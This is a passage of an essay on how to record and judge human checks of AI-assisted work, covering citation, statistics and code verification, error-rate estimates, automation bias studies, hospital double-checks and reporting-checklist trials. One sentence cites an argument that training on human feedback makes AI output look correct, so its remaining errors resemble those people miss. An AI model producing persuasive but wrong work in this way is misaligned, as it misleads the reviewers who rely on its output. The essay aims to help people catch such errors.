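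A changed statement ranks worst because readers would mistake the result for an answer to the author's question. But no label clearly covers a faithful check that shows the claim is false. For example, a script that counted the blanks would match the report's wording and return nearly 23%. The first stage can record the claim as "refuted", but the final label should show that too. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) judges whether a formal version represents a statement separately from whether the statement is true, and allows "not decidable" as an answer. A verification record could likewise have separate columns for the match and the result.

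Humans make decisions at four points in the framework:

- Before the run, they state the claims, the acceptance conditions and any reading that matters to them.
- After the tools finish, they review the chosen readings, the split claims and any read-back that matches only partly.
- After the audit, they decide whether to retry each mismatch, accept it with a label, openly amend the claim or stop.
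- At the end, they accept or reject the verdicts and settle doubtful entries in a report on who decided what.

That last report comes from the conversation between the human and the AI. It counts the turns in which either one changed the next technical step, the scope or an acceptance condition. It quotes the human word for word and describes what each side contributed at the turning points. It gives no overall percentage for the AI's share, because a conceptual correction and thousands of lines of generated code can't be measured in the same unit. For the 0.37 claim, it would record that the AI proposed it and that the human accepted it and chose the reading.

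### What no algorithm can decide

Eigner and colleagues keep a human in the process partly because of a mathematical result. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen prove in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a faithful formal translation is possible. They imagine a textbook that defines n as the smallest natural number for which a certain polynomial equation involving n has no solution in natural numbers. The book then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The remark is true of any number, but if the equation has a solution for every n, r does not exist and a faithful translation is impossible.

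The difficulty is finding out whether such an n exists. For any computer program, there is a polynomial equation, with nine unknowns besides n, that has a solution exactly when the program stops on input n. So some n leaves the equation without a solution exactly when the program runs forever on some input. No algorithm can decide whether such an input exists for every program, even with an imaginary device that could tell whether any program stops on a given input. Lean may not expose the problem, because its library returns 0 as the smallest element of an empty set of natural numbers. A translation can therefore end up with n = 0 and r = 1, and Lean will accept it.

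Bastounis and colleagues also found mismatches in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up. One estimate in the written proof requires four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean version requires five. They accept that the Lean code proves the theorem, but it does so partly by a different argument, so it does not confirm every step of the written proof.

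For ordinary professional work, the result means that no software can reliably judge every translation correctly, so records must allow "undecided" as an entry. People can still settle particular cases. If the equation is x + y = n, then x = n and y = 0 is always a solution, so the textbook's n does not exist. The hospital's claim is even easier to settle, because someone can count the finite list of appointments it concerns.

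The theorem also does not show that people can decide the cases that algorithms cannot. A better reason to involve the author is that only the author knows whether 0.37 was rounded. Human judgment also varies. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, pairs of reviewers agreed on 76% to 91% of the translations in a random sample.

The theorem also gives no estimate of how often translations go wrong in practice. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) reports a manual check of 50 reasoning steps that had passed an automatic logic test. Of the translations, 46 were faithful, three were stronger than the original and one changed its meaning.

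### Citations, statistics and code

Eigner and colleagues require the wording of a result to match the evidence. In mathematics, "proved" is reserved for results with a general proof or an exact certificate. A result tested on particular cases is "checked on examples", and one backed by a floating-point calculation is "numerically supported". Other professional work needs similar terms.

Citing a source involves at least three claims: that the source exists, that it contains any quoted words, and that it supports the point. A working link does not prove that the source exists. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), a study of 100 fabricated citations at a machine learning conference, describes links that open a real but different paper. *CiteAudit* (2026) therefore looks for an authoritative record that matches the title, authors, identifier, venue and year.

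In law, *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) uses court cases to distinguish non-existent citations from wrong page numbers, misquotations and real cases that do not support the point. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) notes that spotting the wrong case is often easier than checking that the cited page supports the proposition.

*Understanding before verifying* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) grades how well a source supports a claim on a six-step scale. A source can be unrelated to the claim, peripheral to it, misreported, contradictory, partially supportive or accurately cited. If several errors apply, the citation gets the most serious one. Three annotators used the scale on 1,444 citations and reached an agreement score of 0.75, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Before grading, the method narrows the sentence to the part the source is supposed to support. If the hospital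 report called its 14% "below the national average" and cited a national survey, the survey would need to support only the national average.

The entry should also state what the checker read. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a test in which detection of miscited papers was almost perfect when the source was accessible, but accuracy fell to 66–80% when the source was behind a paywall.

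For a statistic, the artefact is a dataset together with an analysis. Eigner and colleagues describe a statistical version of their first stage that runs the same plan in Python and R. The AI writes all the code before either program runs, so it cannot adjust a setting after seeing a result. The report lists the claim as supported, not supported or inconclusive, never as proved. Agreement between the programs shows only that the calculation is right for that data and plan. If both had dropped the hospital's blank rows, both would have returned 14%.

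For code, the claim is the requirement, and the artefact is usually a set of tests or a formal specification. Amster and colleagues give the example of a program that should sort a list. If the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list passes. Their benchmark included 182 mismatched pairs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and the code passed verification in all of them.

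A proof may also cover only part of a program. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes more than 105 million automated test runs on a file-compression program with a correctness proof in Lean. The tests found no memory errors in the verified code, but they found a crash in the unverified part that reads archive files and a memory error in the software that runs all Lean programs.

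The proposed terms below adapt the same rule to all three kinds of work. Nobody has tested whether people would use or understand them consistently.

| Type of claim | Entry | What the checker did | What could still be wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Citation | Source found | Matched the title, authors, identifier, venue and year to a real publication | The quotation and the point |
| Citation | Quotation matched | Found the exact words on the cited page | The meaning in context |
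| Citation | Partly supported | Read the passage and found support for a narrower or weaker claim | The rest of the claim |
| Citation | Supported | Read the passage and found support for the whole claim at its stated strength | The source itself |
| Statistic | Copied correctly | Compared the number in the text with the output | The analysis and the data |
| Statistic | Reproduced | Ran the same code on the same data | Errors in the code or the data |
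| Statistic | Recomputed | Wrote new code from the stated definition without seeing the old code | The data, or a shared misreading |
| Statistic | Traced to source | Counted again from the original records | The records themselves |
| Code | Passed tests | Ran a named set of tests | Requirements that the tests omit |
| Code | Stress-tested | Ran a stated number of generated inputs | Other inputs, and wrong results that cause no visible failure |
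| Code | Property proved | Had a proof accepted and compared the property with the requirement | Unverified parts and the software underneath |

A weaker check can find errors that a stronger one misses. Automated tests found faults in the compression program that its proof did not cover, and a recount from the booking system would not reveal a typing error in the hospital's summary. An entry should therefore list every check made on a claim, including those that failed or were inconclusive. The record also needs separate entries for how many claims each check covered and how many errors it was likely to catch.

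## Recording how strong the check was

A record can list a claim as checked whether the check would have caught almost any error or almost none. The strength of a check depends on its coverage (the share of claims checked) and its detection rate (the share of errors in those claims that it finds).

### How many errors remain

Suppose that a share e of the claims in a document is wrong, and that a check has coverage c and detection rate s. The check finds a share c × s of all the errors. If the author corrects each one, the remaining error rate is about

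e(1 − cs).

Take a report with 200 claims, of which 5%, or 10, are wrong. A colleague who checks 60% of the claims and catches 80% of the errors in them will find 10 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 4.8 errors on average and leave 5.2. The error rate falls from 5% to 2.6%. Other checks of the same report would give these results:

| Coverage | Detection rate | Errors found | Errors left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 80% | 4.8 | 5.2 |
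| 60% | 100% | 6 | 4 |
| 100% | 80% | 8 | 2 |
| 100% | 30% | 3 | 7 |

A statement that the authors checked every claim is compatible with both of the last two rows.

The formula assumes that corrections add no new errors and that errors are as common among the checked claims as among the rest. Good checkers deliberately break the second assumption by checking the riskiest claims first. If the 120 claims the colleague checked contain 8 of the 10 errors, the check finds 6.4 and leaves 3.6. Readers therefore need to know how the checker chose the claims and how many were checked.

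The detection rate also depends on the type of error. Rerunning the hospital's code might catch a mistyped number but not the dropped rows.

Nobody knows e in advance, but a reader can estimate it from the number of errors found. If the colleague found 5 errors with the coverage and detection rate above, those were about 48% of the total, so the report started with about 10 errors and still has about 5. The reader needs the 5 corrections in the record to make this estimate, though an author may be tempted to leave them out because they look bad.

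### Estimating the detection rate

One way to estimate s is to plant errors. If someone inserts 20 known mistakes into a copy of the report and the checker finds 16, the detection rate is about 80%. Twenty errors give only a rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval of 56% to 94%.

A bigger problem is that planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to review greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers planted errors modelled on mistakes language models made in earlier work. Reviewers caught 82% of the mistyped numbers and about 77% of the numbers taken from the wrong year or emissions category, but only 31% of the errors that required them to apply the definitions in the instructions. A test that used only mistyped numbers would have greatly overstated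 these reviewers' ability to find errors.

Real AI errors may be harder to catch than planted ones. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that training on human feedback rewards output that looks correct to people, so the remaining errors will resemble the ones people miss. If so, tests with planted errors will overestimate how many real errors a check catches, unless the planted errors come from real mistakes that somebody found late.

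Two checkers can also estimate their detection rates by comparing results. Suppose Ana and Ben separately check the same claims in a report. Ana finds 12 errors, Ben finds 10, and 8 of these errors are on both lists. Ana found 8 of Ben's 10, which suggests that she catches about 80% of errors. If her 12 are 80% of the total, the report contains 12 ÷ 0.8 = 15 errors. Together they found 12 + 10 − 8 = 14, so they both missed about one.

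This estimate is reliable only if Ana is equally likely to find an error whether or not Ben found it. Usually she is more likely to find the errors he found, because some errors are easier for everyone to spot. Suppose the report has 10 more errors that can be found only by checking the booking system, and neither of them opens it. The calculation still gives 15, but the true total is 25 and Ana's detection rate is 48%. Dividing the work has the opposite effect and makes the estimate too high. If Ana concentrates on numbers and Ben on citations, they might find only 4 errors in common, and the estimate would rise to 12 × 10 ÷ 4 = 30.

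Reviewers' judgments can be correlated if they see the same AI output, even if the reviewers never meet. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement between reviewers may overstate quality when they all started from the same suggestions.

### When a check finds no errors

Working backwards fails when the checker finds no errors, because the estimate of remaining errors is then zero, however few claims the checker read. A random sample is more useful because it still gives an upper limit on the error rate. If the true error rate is e, the chance that 60 randomly chosen claims are all correct is about (1 − e)^60, which falls to 5% when e is 4.9%. Finding no errors in 60 such claims therefore puts the 95% upper limit on the error rate near 5%.

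The shortcut, called the rule of three, is to divide 3 by the number of claims checked. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A limit of 1% requires 300 claims without an error. If a report has 200 claims, an error-free sample of 60 gives a slightly lower limit than the rule does, because the sample is a large part of the whole, but it still cannot rule out 8 errors in the report.

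The rule also assumes that the checker would notice every error in the sample. If the checker notices only 80% of errors, the 60 claims count as 48, and the limit rises to about 6%. If the consultant picked the 60 claims that were easiest to check, the result sets no limit on the error rate in the other 140.

### Double-checking medicines

Many hospitals require two nurses to verify certain medicines before a patient receives them. Policies often ask for an independent check, in which the second nurse forms a view before seeing the first nurse's answer. According to *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, the second nurse should compare the prepared dose with the original order and only then look at the first nurse's verification.

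In *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, Westbrook (2026) reports that her team observed 298 nurses giving more than 5,100 doses of medicine in a children's hospital. Policy required an independent double-check for nearly 70% of the doses. Nurses checked independently in only 1% of those cases. In 93%, they shared information during the check, such as the name of the drug the second nurse was about to verify. Two signatures on a chart would not show whether the check was independent.

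Where policy required a double-check, error rates hardly differed between doses that got one (72 errors per 100 doses) and doses that did not (71 per 100). Where the check was optional, there were 29 errors per 100 doses when nurses chose to double-check and 37 when they did not. These figures count departures from hospital procedure as errors. Nurses may be more intent on finding mistakes when they choose to double-check than when they have to get a second signature. But the study was observational, so the double-checked doses may have differed from the others in other ways.

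The study could not test whether independence helps, because only 36 of the required checks were independent. Earlier research had the same gap. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 13 studies, only three of which reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from the rest. Of the three good-quality studies in the review, one found fewer errors with double-checking, one found no association, and one reported only how often nurses followed the policy. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison in which errors fell from 2.98 to 2.12 per 1,000 medicines, but the researchers who made that comparison questioned whether the difference was clinically relevant.

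Westbrook's team then ran a randomised trial in which 82 nurses worked through simulations with planted errors. Nurses caught 66.3% of the errors when checking alone and 77.7% when checking independently in pairs. If the two nurses' misses were unrelated, a pair would be expected to catch 1 − 0.337², or about 89%, rather than 77.7%. Some errors were probably hard for everyone. Westbrook also points to social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a shared task, and reports that nurses were 10% less likely to detect errors when working in pairs than alone.

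Only nurses with at least five years' experience benefited from working in pairs. Their detection rate rose from 63% alone to 83% in pairs, while less experienced nurses caught 73% alone and 67% in pairs, a difference that could be due to chance. Most nurses said that independent checks were not feasible on a busy ward. Westbrook wants hospitals to drop mandatory double-checks and let nurses decide when they need one. She cites a US children's intensive care unit that did so for high-risk medicines and saw no increase in errors among 4,417 children over 40 months.

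*Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors that were already present when nurses did their double-check, all of which reached the patient. In 14 cases the nurses checked the incorrect step but did not recognise the mistake, a failure of detection. In the other 15 they apparently never checked that step, a failure of coverage. In another simulation, *Opioid Room of Horrors*, participants completed a median of one of the seven double-check items. Recording either check only as "done" would leave out most of this information.

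### How often people miss AI errors

Someone reviewing AI output has already seen the answer they are checking, like a second nurse who hears the name of the drug before checking it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The report notes that the size of this bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

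A wrong AI suggestion can make a reviewer much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones, so expertise gave only partial protection. The AI was simulated and wrong unusually often, so these figures are not error rates for a working clinic.

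Training in AI may not be enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in which both groups of physicians received AI advice, but one group's advice contained errors. That group scored 14 percentage points lower, according to the newsletter AI-Rx. The gap measures the effect of the errors, although AI-Rx presents it as the effect of using AI.

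In the study by Beck and colleagues, people who were sceptical of AI were more accurate because they let fewer errors through. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no difference. Half the participants had to supply the correct number whenever they marked an AI figure as wrong. This group marked fewer figures as wrong, which Beck and colleagues present as a warning that extra effort discourages corrections. But the group also raised fewer false alarms, and its overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. In a verification record, reporting a suspected error should probably take no more work than approving the claim, since someone else can find the correct figure later.

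### Deciding first, or seeing the AI's reasons

One way to keep the AI's answer from influencing the checker is to withhold it until the checker has reached a view. According to research summarised in *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulation in AI conversations, making people commit to a judgment first has reduced automation bias more reliably than giving them explanations, at least in one-off decisions. But in an experiment in which 373 participants predicted violence by psychiatric patients, three interventions of this kind failed to reduce bias, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *Is That Clear?* (2026) adds that people tend to dislike interventions that make them deliberate, even when these reduce overreliance. Workers may therefore skip the step when they can.

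Evidence on explanations is less encouraging. *Is That Clear?* cites research in which explanations led people to accept more AI recommendations, whether or not they were right. It and *AI Watchdog* both summarise five experiments with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking them took less effort than doing the task. The consultant's AI could have stated that it "excluded 5,000 rows with no attendance recorded", which a manager could question in seconds. A fluent paragraph about national trends in missed appointments would have made the 14% figure more believable without helping the manager check it.

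*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to contradict this. In the study, 101 US radiologists each assessed 20 cases, with or without advice from GPT-4, which is now several generations old. Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the standard answer with little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped physicians find and correct the model's errors.

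Their other figures don't support that. When the diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the advice about as often with the step-by-step reasoning (30.4% of cases) as with the standard answer (30.6%). The model was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, in 80% of cases compared with 75%. The radiologists may have benefited from better advice and from more confidence in correct advice. Another format, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, did more harm. Radiologists who saw it followed the top suggestion in 80% of cases where the diagnosis and explanation were both wrong.

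### A protocol for accountants

A verification record could show whether the checker had a view before seeing the AI's. Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, propose a protocol that builds this into the work. It applies to judgments such as whether a company can stay in business or how much a bank will lose on its loans, and it has four stages:

1. The accountant records an estimate, the evidence for it and a confidence level from 0 to 100%. The software hides the AI's output until this is done.
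2. The AI gives its conclusion claim by claim, with a link to the source of each claim and a list of missing information and unresolved assumptions.
3. The accountant answers three questions: whether they agree, what evidence they used that the AI did not (or the reverse), and where their reasoning differs.
4. The accountant writes and signs a final conclusion, which may differ from the AI's. The record keeps all the earlier stages.

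If a claim is contested or lacks support, the accountant must resolve the problem, accept it with a reason or withhold the decision. In an invented example, a loan portfolio of 1,000,000 has a 3% chance of default and would lose 40% of its value if it defaulted, so the expected loss is 1,000,000 × 0.03 × 0.4 = 12,000. The 12,000 stays in the record, but the accountant withholds a conclusion about the bank's allowance for losses because nobody has established that the economic scenarios behind it are adequate.

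Huang and colleagues have not tested whether accountants reach better judgments with the proposed protocol. They acknowledge that accountants might become attached to a wrong first estimate or treat the questions as a formality. Earlier experiments found auditors too reluctant to accept AI advice, and an extra checkpoint could lead such auditors to reject more good advice. Their proposed experiment would collect a first estimate from every participant, so it could measure the value of the questions but not the value of making an estimate first.

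The first stage would still be useful to a reader, because an estimate saved before the AI's output appeared is much better evidence of independence than a later statement that the accountant "independently reviewed" the result. Software can confirm the order of the steps, but not whether the accountant thought hard about the estimate or had already asked another AI.

### Study materials checked by a tutor

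*Verified, not generated* (Dang and Nguyen, 2026) comes closer to testing a visible verification record in ordinary use. It covers a first-year economics course at a UK university, with two halves each worth 50 marks in a single exam. In 2024/25, the lecturer used Google's NotebookLM to turn slides and readings into podcasts, FAQs and study guides for the second half. A teaching assistant compared every output with the source documents and redid sections that were vague or did not fit the course. Students received the materials with the teaching assistant's name and the label "AI-generated and academically verified". The first half had no such materials, and neither half had them the year before. Each year's class had 85 students.

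| Average exam mark out of 50 | 2023/24 | 2024/25 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First half, no AI materials in either year | 35.87 | 34.26 | −1.61 |
| Second half, verified AI materials in 2024/25 | 34.12 | 34.85 | +0.73 |

The second half therefore gained 2.34 marks relative to the first, mostly because marks in the first half fell. Weaker students accounted for most of the difference. The share of marks below 30, an important boundary for degree grades, fell from 23.5% to 10.6% in the second half. It rose from 7.1% to 18.8% in the first, so the second half improved by 24.7 percentage points relative to the first. This improvement held when Dang and Nguyen removed the lowest-scoring students from the earlier class, but the average gain in marks shrank and was no longer statistically significant.

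Dang and Nguyen suggest that a tutor's check spares weaker students a task they are the least able to do. That may be true, but no students received the same materials unchecked, so the benefit could have come from having podcasts and quizzes at all. Students may also have moved revision time from one half of the course to the other. Dang and Nguyen give no count of the errors the assistant corrected, so readers cannot estimate how many there were originally or how many remained.

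The label affected how students used the materials. In notes from interviews and feedback with 36 students, one said, "I don't trust an AI. But I do trust my GTA [graduate teaching assistant]." Another stopped listening for mistakes after seeing the label, while a third became more critical. Dang and Nguyen warn that a label can remain after the checking behind it becomes cursory, and that students who had become less watchful would then be worse off than if they had never seen it.

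### What to record about a check

The evidence suggests recording the facts in this table. The examples are hypothetical entries for the hospital report.

| Fact | Why it matters | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of claims checked, and how the checker chose them | Gives the coverage, and shows whether the result applies to the rest | 60 of 200 claims, chosen at random |
| Method and source | Determines which errors the check could find | Counted missed appointments in the booking system |
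| What the checker had already seen | Shows whether the check was independent | Had not seen the 14%, the code or the AI's explanation |
| The checker's relevant experience | Affects the detection rate, though it does not guarantee a high one | Six years of managing outpatient data |
| Errors found, by type | Lets the reader estimate how many remain | One wrong rate and two mistyped numbers |
| Any test of the detection rate | Shows how much weight a clean result can bear | Caught 16 of 20 planted errors, all of them typing mistakes |

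The last row will have to stay blank in most records, since few workplaces have tested their checkers. Readers can still tell a lot about how strong the check was from the method and from what the checker had seen.

The time spent on a check is a poor measure of its strength. Beck and colleagues found almost no correlation between time and accuracy, and reviewers spent an average of 55 seconds on a figure whether they judged it correctly or not. Slower reviewers did better once the analysis adjusted for their age, sex, ethnicity and attitudes to AI, but they also raised more false alarms. In the children's hospital, the second nurse spent an average of 6.4 minutes on each double-check, but compulsory double-checks had no measurable benefit.

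A fall in checking time is also hard to interpret. *Using a Human-AI Teaming Approach to Create and Curate Scientific Datasets* (Bölücü, Irons and colleagues, 2026) tracked researchers as they corrected data that an AI had extracted from scientific documents. One environmental scientist's time per document fell from 13 minutes to 3, and the share of values the scientist changed fell from 35% to 3%. The AI had learned from earlier corrections, so it may have made fewer mistakes, but the figures would look similar if the scientist had stopped checking closely. Planting a few errors in the later documents would have helped distinguish between these explanations.

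The time spent on a check is more useful for showing that it was inadequate than for showing that it was thorough. Nobody can compare 60 claims with their sources in two minutes. Dang and Nguyen recommend logging the time and the changes for each item, so that a course team can notice a decline before it affects students. That seems a sensible use of the recorded time, provided nobody assumes that a long check was a good one.

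## Does asking authors for a checklist improve reporting?

The easiest way to get a verification record is to ask for one. Medical journals have long asked authors to complete reporting checklists, and researchers have tested in randomised trials whether this improves reporting. A checklist at submission or revision seems to add very little to what authors report if nobody compares the answers with the paper. Templates that guide authors as they write have worked better in some studies but not all.

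### A request at submission

Hair, Macleod and Sena (2019), in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, tested whether asking authors for a checklist improved reporting at PLOS ONE, a large open-access journal. They used ARRIVE, a checklist for animal research that covers details such as how the researchers housed the animals and assigned them to groups. The trial, called IICARus, randomised 1,689 new manuscripts between March and June 2015. For 845 of them, the journal emailed the authors to say that they had to complete the checklist, with a page number for each item, before review could continue. The other 844 went through the normal process.

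The journal did not strictly enforce the checklist requirement. If authors ignored a second request, their manuscript still went ahead, and nobody at the journal compared the completed checklists with the papers. Authors, editors and peer reviewers did not know a trial was under way.

The journal accepted 672 of the manuscripts, 340 without the request and 332 with it. Two trained reviewers scored each one on ARRIVE's 38 subitems without knowing its group, and a third settled their disagreements. No paper complied with all the subitems. The median paper reported 36.8% of the relevant subitems without the request and 39.5% with it. The only subitem that improved significantly was details of animal husbandry, such as food, water and lighting, which 52.1% of papers gave without the request and 74.1% with it.

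After the email request, 301 of the 332 accepted papers in the checklist group came with a completed checklist. Leaving out the other 31 hardly changed the results. The request raised the median time in the editorial office from six days to nine.

### Was full compliance too strict?

Hair and colleagues chose full compliance as their main outcome and designed the trial to detect a rise from 1% to 10%, which was probably unrealistic. If a careful author had an independent 90% chance of reporting each of the 38 subitems, the probability of reporting all of them would be 0.9^38, or about 1.8%. Only one of the 672 papers fully reported the subitem on the animals' characteristics and health before the experiment, so that subitem alone ruled out full compliance for almost every paper.

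Scores are also low outside animal research. *Quality of randomized controlled trials and systematic reviews in pediatric surgery* rated only one of 82 trials as adequately reported, and the median trial covered 19 of 37 checklist items.

Asking for a checklist looks slightly better on a less strict measure. In IICARus, 29 of the 38 subitems were more common in the checklist group, six were less common and three were equally common. The same papers contributed to all 38 comparisons, so they are not independent tests, but the pattern suggests a small real gain. The difference between the medians is about one extra subitem per paper. The trial could easily have missed a gain of that size, because it was designed to detect larger changes, such as a rise from 30% to 50% in a single subitem.

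The scoring also hid a difference between randomisation and blinding. ARRIVE combines them in one subitem, and compliance with it rose only from 8.3% to 10.5%. When Hair and colleagues scored them separately, the share of papers reporting whether animals were assigned at random rose from 29.1% to 41.5%, while the share reporting blinding went from 18.8% to 19.2%. They had not planned this comparison and did not test it statistically. Still, random assignment matters more to most readers than cage lighting, so the request may have achieved something useful.

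Even on this generous reading, the median paper left out about 60% of the ARRIVE checklist. A trial of verification records should score each entry separately, because counting only perfect records would miss most improvements.

### A tailored checklist at revision

A shorter, better-fitting list might work. Hopewell, Boutron and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting*, tested one for CONSORT, the main reporting checklist for randomised trials. CONSORT has 25 items, plus extensions for particular designs and treatments, so an author may need to combine several lists. The WebCONSORT website combined them automatically.

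The trial took place at 46 journals that recommended CONSORT but did not require a completed checklist. When editors asked authors for revisions, they included a link to the website in the letter. All authors who registered received a tool for drawing a diagram of how patients moved through their trials, and half also received a tailored checklist. Authors with the checklist were supposed to report every item on it and send the completed list to the editor.

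Hopewell and colleagues scored the ten main items that experts considered most important and most poorly reported, plus five for each relevant extension, which avoids much of the problem with full compliance. On average, authors reported 51% of these items with the checklist and 47% without it, a difference of 4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2 to 10). The researchers had hoped for a difference of 15 points, which is well outside the interval.

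The trial was smaller than planned. Hopewell and colleagues randomised 324 manuscripts but analysed only 197. Most of the others were not reports of randomised trials, although the instructions to editors specified only those. Authors had chosen the wrong extensions for almost a quarter of the manuscripts analysed, so some received a checklist that did not fit their study. When the researchers dropped the wrongly chosen extensions from the scoring, the difference was still only 5 points.

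Nobody knows how many eligible authors ignored the link, or how many of those with a checklist sent it in. The people who registered were probably more cooperative than average, which makes the small difference more discouraging. A verification form that branches by type of work could also fail if people choose the wrong branch. A consultant who chooses "text editing" for an analysis would never see the questions about data.

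### Journals that endorse a checklist

Comparisons between journals show more favourable results. *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) combined 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. It mainly compared journals that endorsed CONSORT with journals that did not. Endorsement could mean anything from a sentence in the instructions for authors to a compulsory checklist.

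Endorsing journals did better on 25 of 27 measures, and the difference was statistically significant for five. For example, their papers were 1.81 times as likely (99% confidence interval 1.25 to 2.61) to describe allocation concealment, which is how researchers stopped staff from foreseeing the next patient's treatment. They were also 1.59 times as likely to explain how the researchers generated the random sequence. Papers in both groups described the treatments equally often.

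None of the 50 evaluations was a randomised trial, and journals that endorse CONSORT may differ from others in other ways. Suppose a journal that endorses CONSORT also employs a statistician who asks every author about allocation concealment, and 60% of its papers describe it. At a journal with no endorsement and no statistician, 33% do. The endorsing journal's papers are then 1.8 times as likely to describe allocation concealment, even if no author read the endorsement. Endorsing journals may also attract more experienced research teams. Three of the five reviewers declared that they had led the development of CONSORT. The reviewers acknowledge that differences in editorial policy and general improvement over time could explain some of the results.

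Changes over time are a particular problem for before-and-after comparisons. *Relation of completeness of reporting of health research to journals' endorsement* (Stevens, Shamseer and colleagues, 2014) looked at 101 other reporting guidelines and found evaluations of endorsement for only nine. In seven of the ten evaluations that compared papers before and after endorsement, some of the "before" papers were older than the guideline. Any improvement could therefore reflect the guideline's publication, or years of better training, instead of the journal's endorsement. Almost none of the individual items differed significantly, and Stevens and colleagues concluded that the evidence was insufficient.

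Such comparisons can also understate an effect, because some endorsements hardly reach authors. *Endorsements of five reporting guidelines for biomedical research by journals* (Wang, Wolfram and Gilbert, 2024) examined 559 journals and found that practices were inconsistent and that journals may not tell authors directly which guidelines they endorse. But poor communication cannot explain the weak results of IICARus, where the journal emailed every author in the checklist group.

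*Reporting preclinical anesthesia study (REPEAT)* suggests that journals' endorsement of reporting guidelines may most easily change whether articles name one. In journals that endorsed guidelines for animal research, 59% of 41 articles named a reporting guideline, compared with 0.8% of 241 articles in other journals. Articles in the endorsing journals were no more likely to report most of the items in the guidelines, and they were less likely to describe how researchers assigned animals to groups. The groups of articles were small and not randomised. Still, a request for AI checks could easily have the same result, where many more reports mention a verification standard but few describe a check.

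### Templates for the writing stage

A template puts the questions in the document while the author is still writing it. The most favourable trial, *Impact of an online writing aid tool* (Barnes, Boutron and colleagues, 2015), gave 41 master's and doctoral students four hours to write the methods section of a paper, each working from the protocol (the detailed plan) of a different real trial. The section had six parts. For three of them, chosen at random, the student saw CONSORT reminders and examples above the text box.

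Completeness averaged 7.1 out of 10 with the reminders and 5.0 without them, a difference of 2.1 points (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.7). The reminders improved the description of the trial's design most, but did not clearly improve the descriptions of blinding or outcomes. The sections students wrote with the reminders were also more complete than the published papers on the same trials, which averaged 5.4.

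These were good conditions for a template. The students had four hours with no other work, two researchers supervised them, and they had the protocol in front of them. The scorers counted an item as fully reported if the student noted that the protocol lacked the detail. That seems fair, since it is useful for a reader to know that something is missing, but it also let students score well without having the information.

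Blanco, Donadio and Cadellans-Arróniz (2024), in *Enhancing reporting through structure*, compared 17 trial protocols that students on a physiotherapy master's course in Barcelona wrote for their theses in 2020–21 with 17 from the following year, when students received a template. The template's subheadings came from SPIRIT, a reporting guideline for trial protocols. The average number of adequately reported items rose from 6.35 to 8.24 out of ten. After adjustment for language and submission attempt, the difference was 1.79 items (95% confidence interval 0.58 to 3.00). The number of protocols that described possible harms rose from zero to eight.

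The scorers did not know which year a protocol came from, and both years had a three-hour class on the SPIRIT items. But each year had different students, who were not randomly assigned. Stronger students or keener supervisors in the second year would have produced the same pattern, and with only 17 protocols a year, a few good students could shift the average noticeably.

In *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates*, Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025) report the GRReaT trial, which tested templates on authors writing up their own health research. One group received a Word template with guideline items under each heading and links to examples. The other received some general advice and a recommendation to use the right guideline. The researchers promised everyone a free expert check of the finished manuscript.

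The researchers wanted 206 participants, recruited 130 and could analyse only 37 manuscripts, 18 from the template group and 19 from the other. Authors with the template fully reported 57% of the items, compared with 50% for those without it. The difference was 6.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4.6 to 18.4), so the template may have done nothing or may have improved reporting a great deal. Both groups may also have been more careful than usual because they were promised an expert check.

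Even among those who finished, only about half reported using the recommended guideline (ten of the 18 authors in the template group and eight of the 19 in the other group). The 93 people who dropped out or whose manuscripts the researchers excluded may have used it even less.

The table converts the scores to percentages. The studies scored different items, so only the differences within each row are a fair comparison.

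| Study | What authors received | Papers scored | Without | With | Difference in points (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hair and colleagues | Checklist at submission | 672 | 37% | 40% | 3 (medians, no interval given) |
| Hopewell and colleagues | Tailored checklist at revision | 197 | 47% | 51% | 4 (−2 to 10) |
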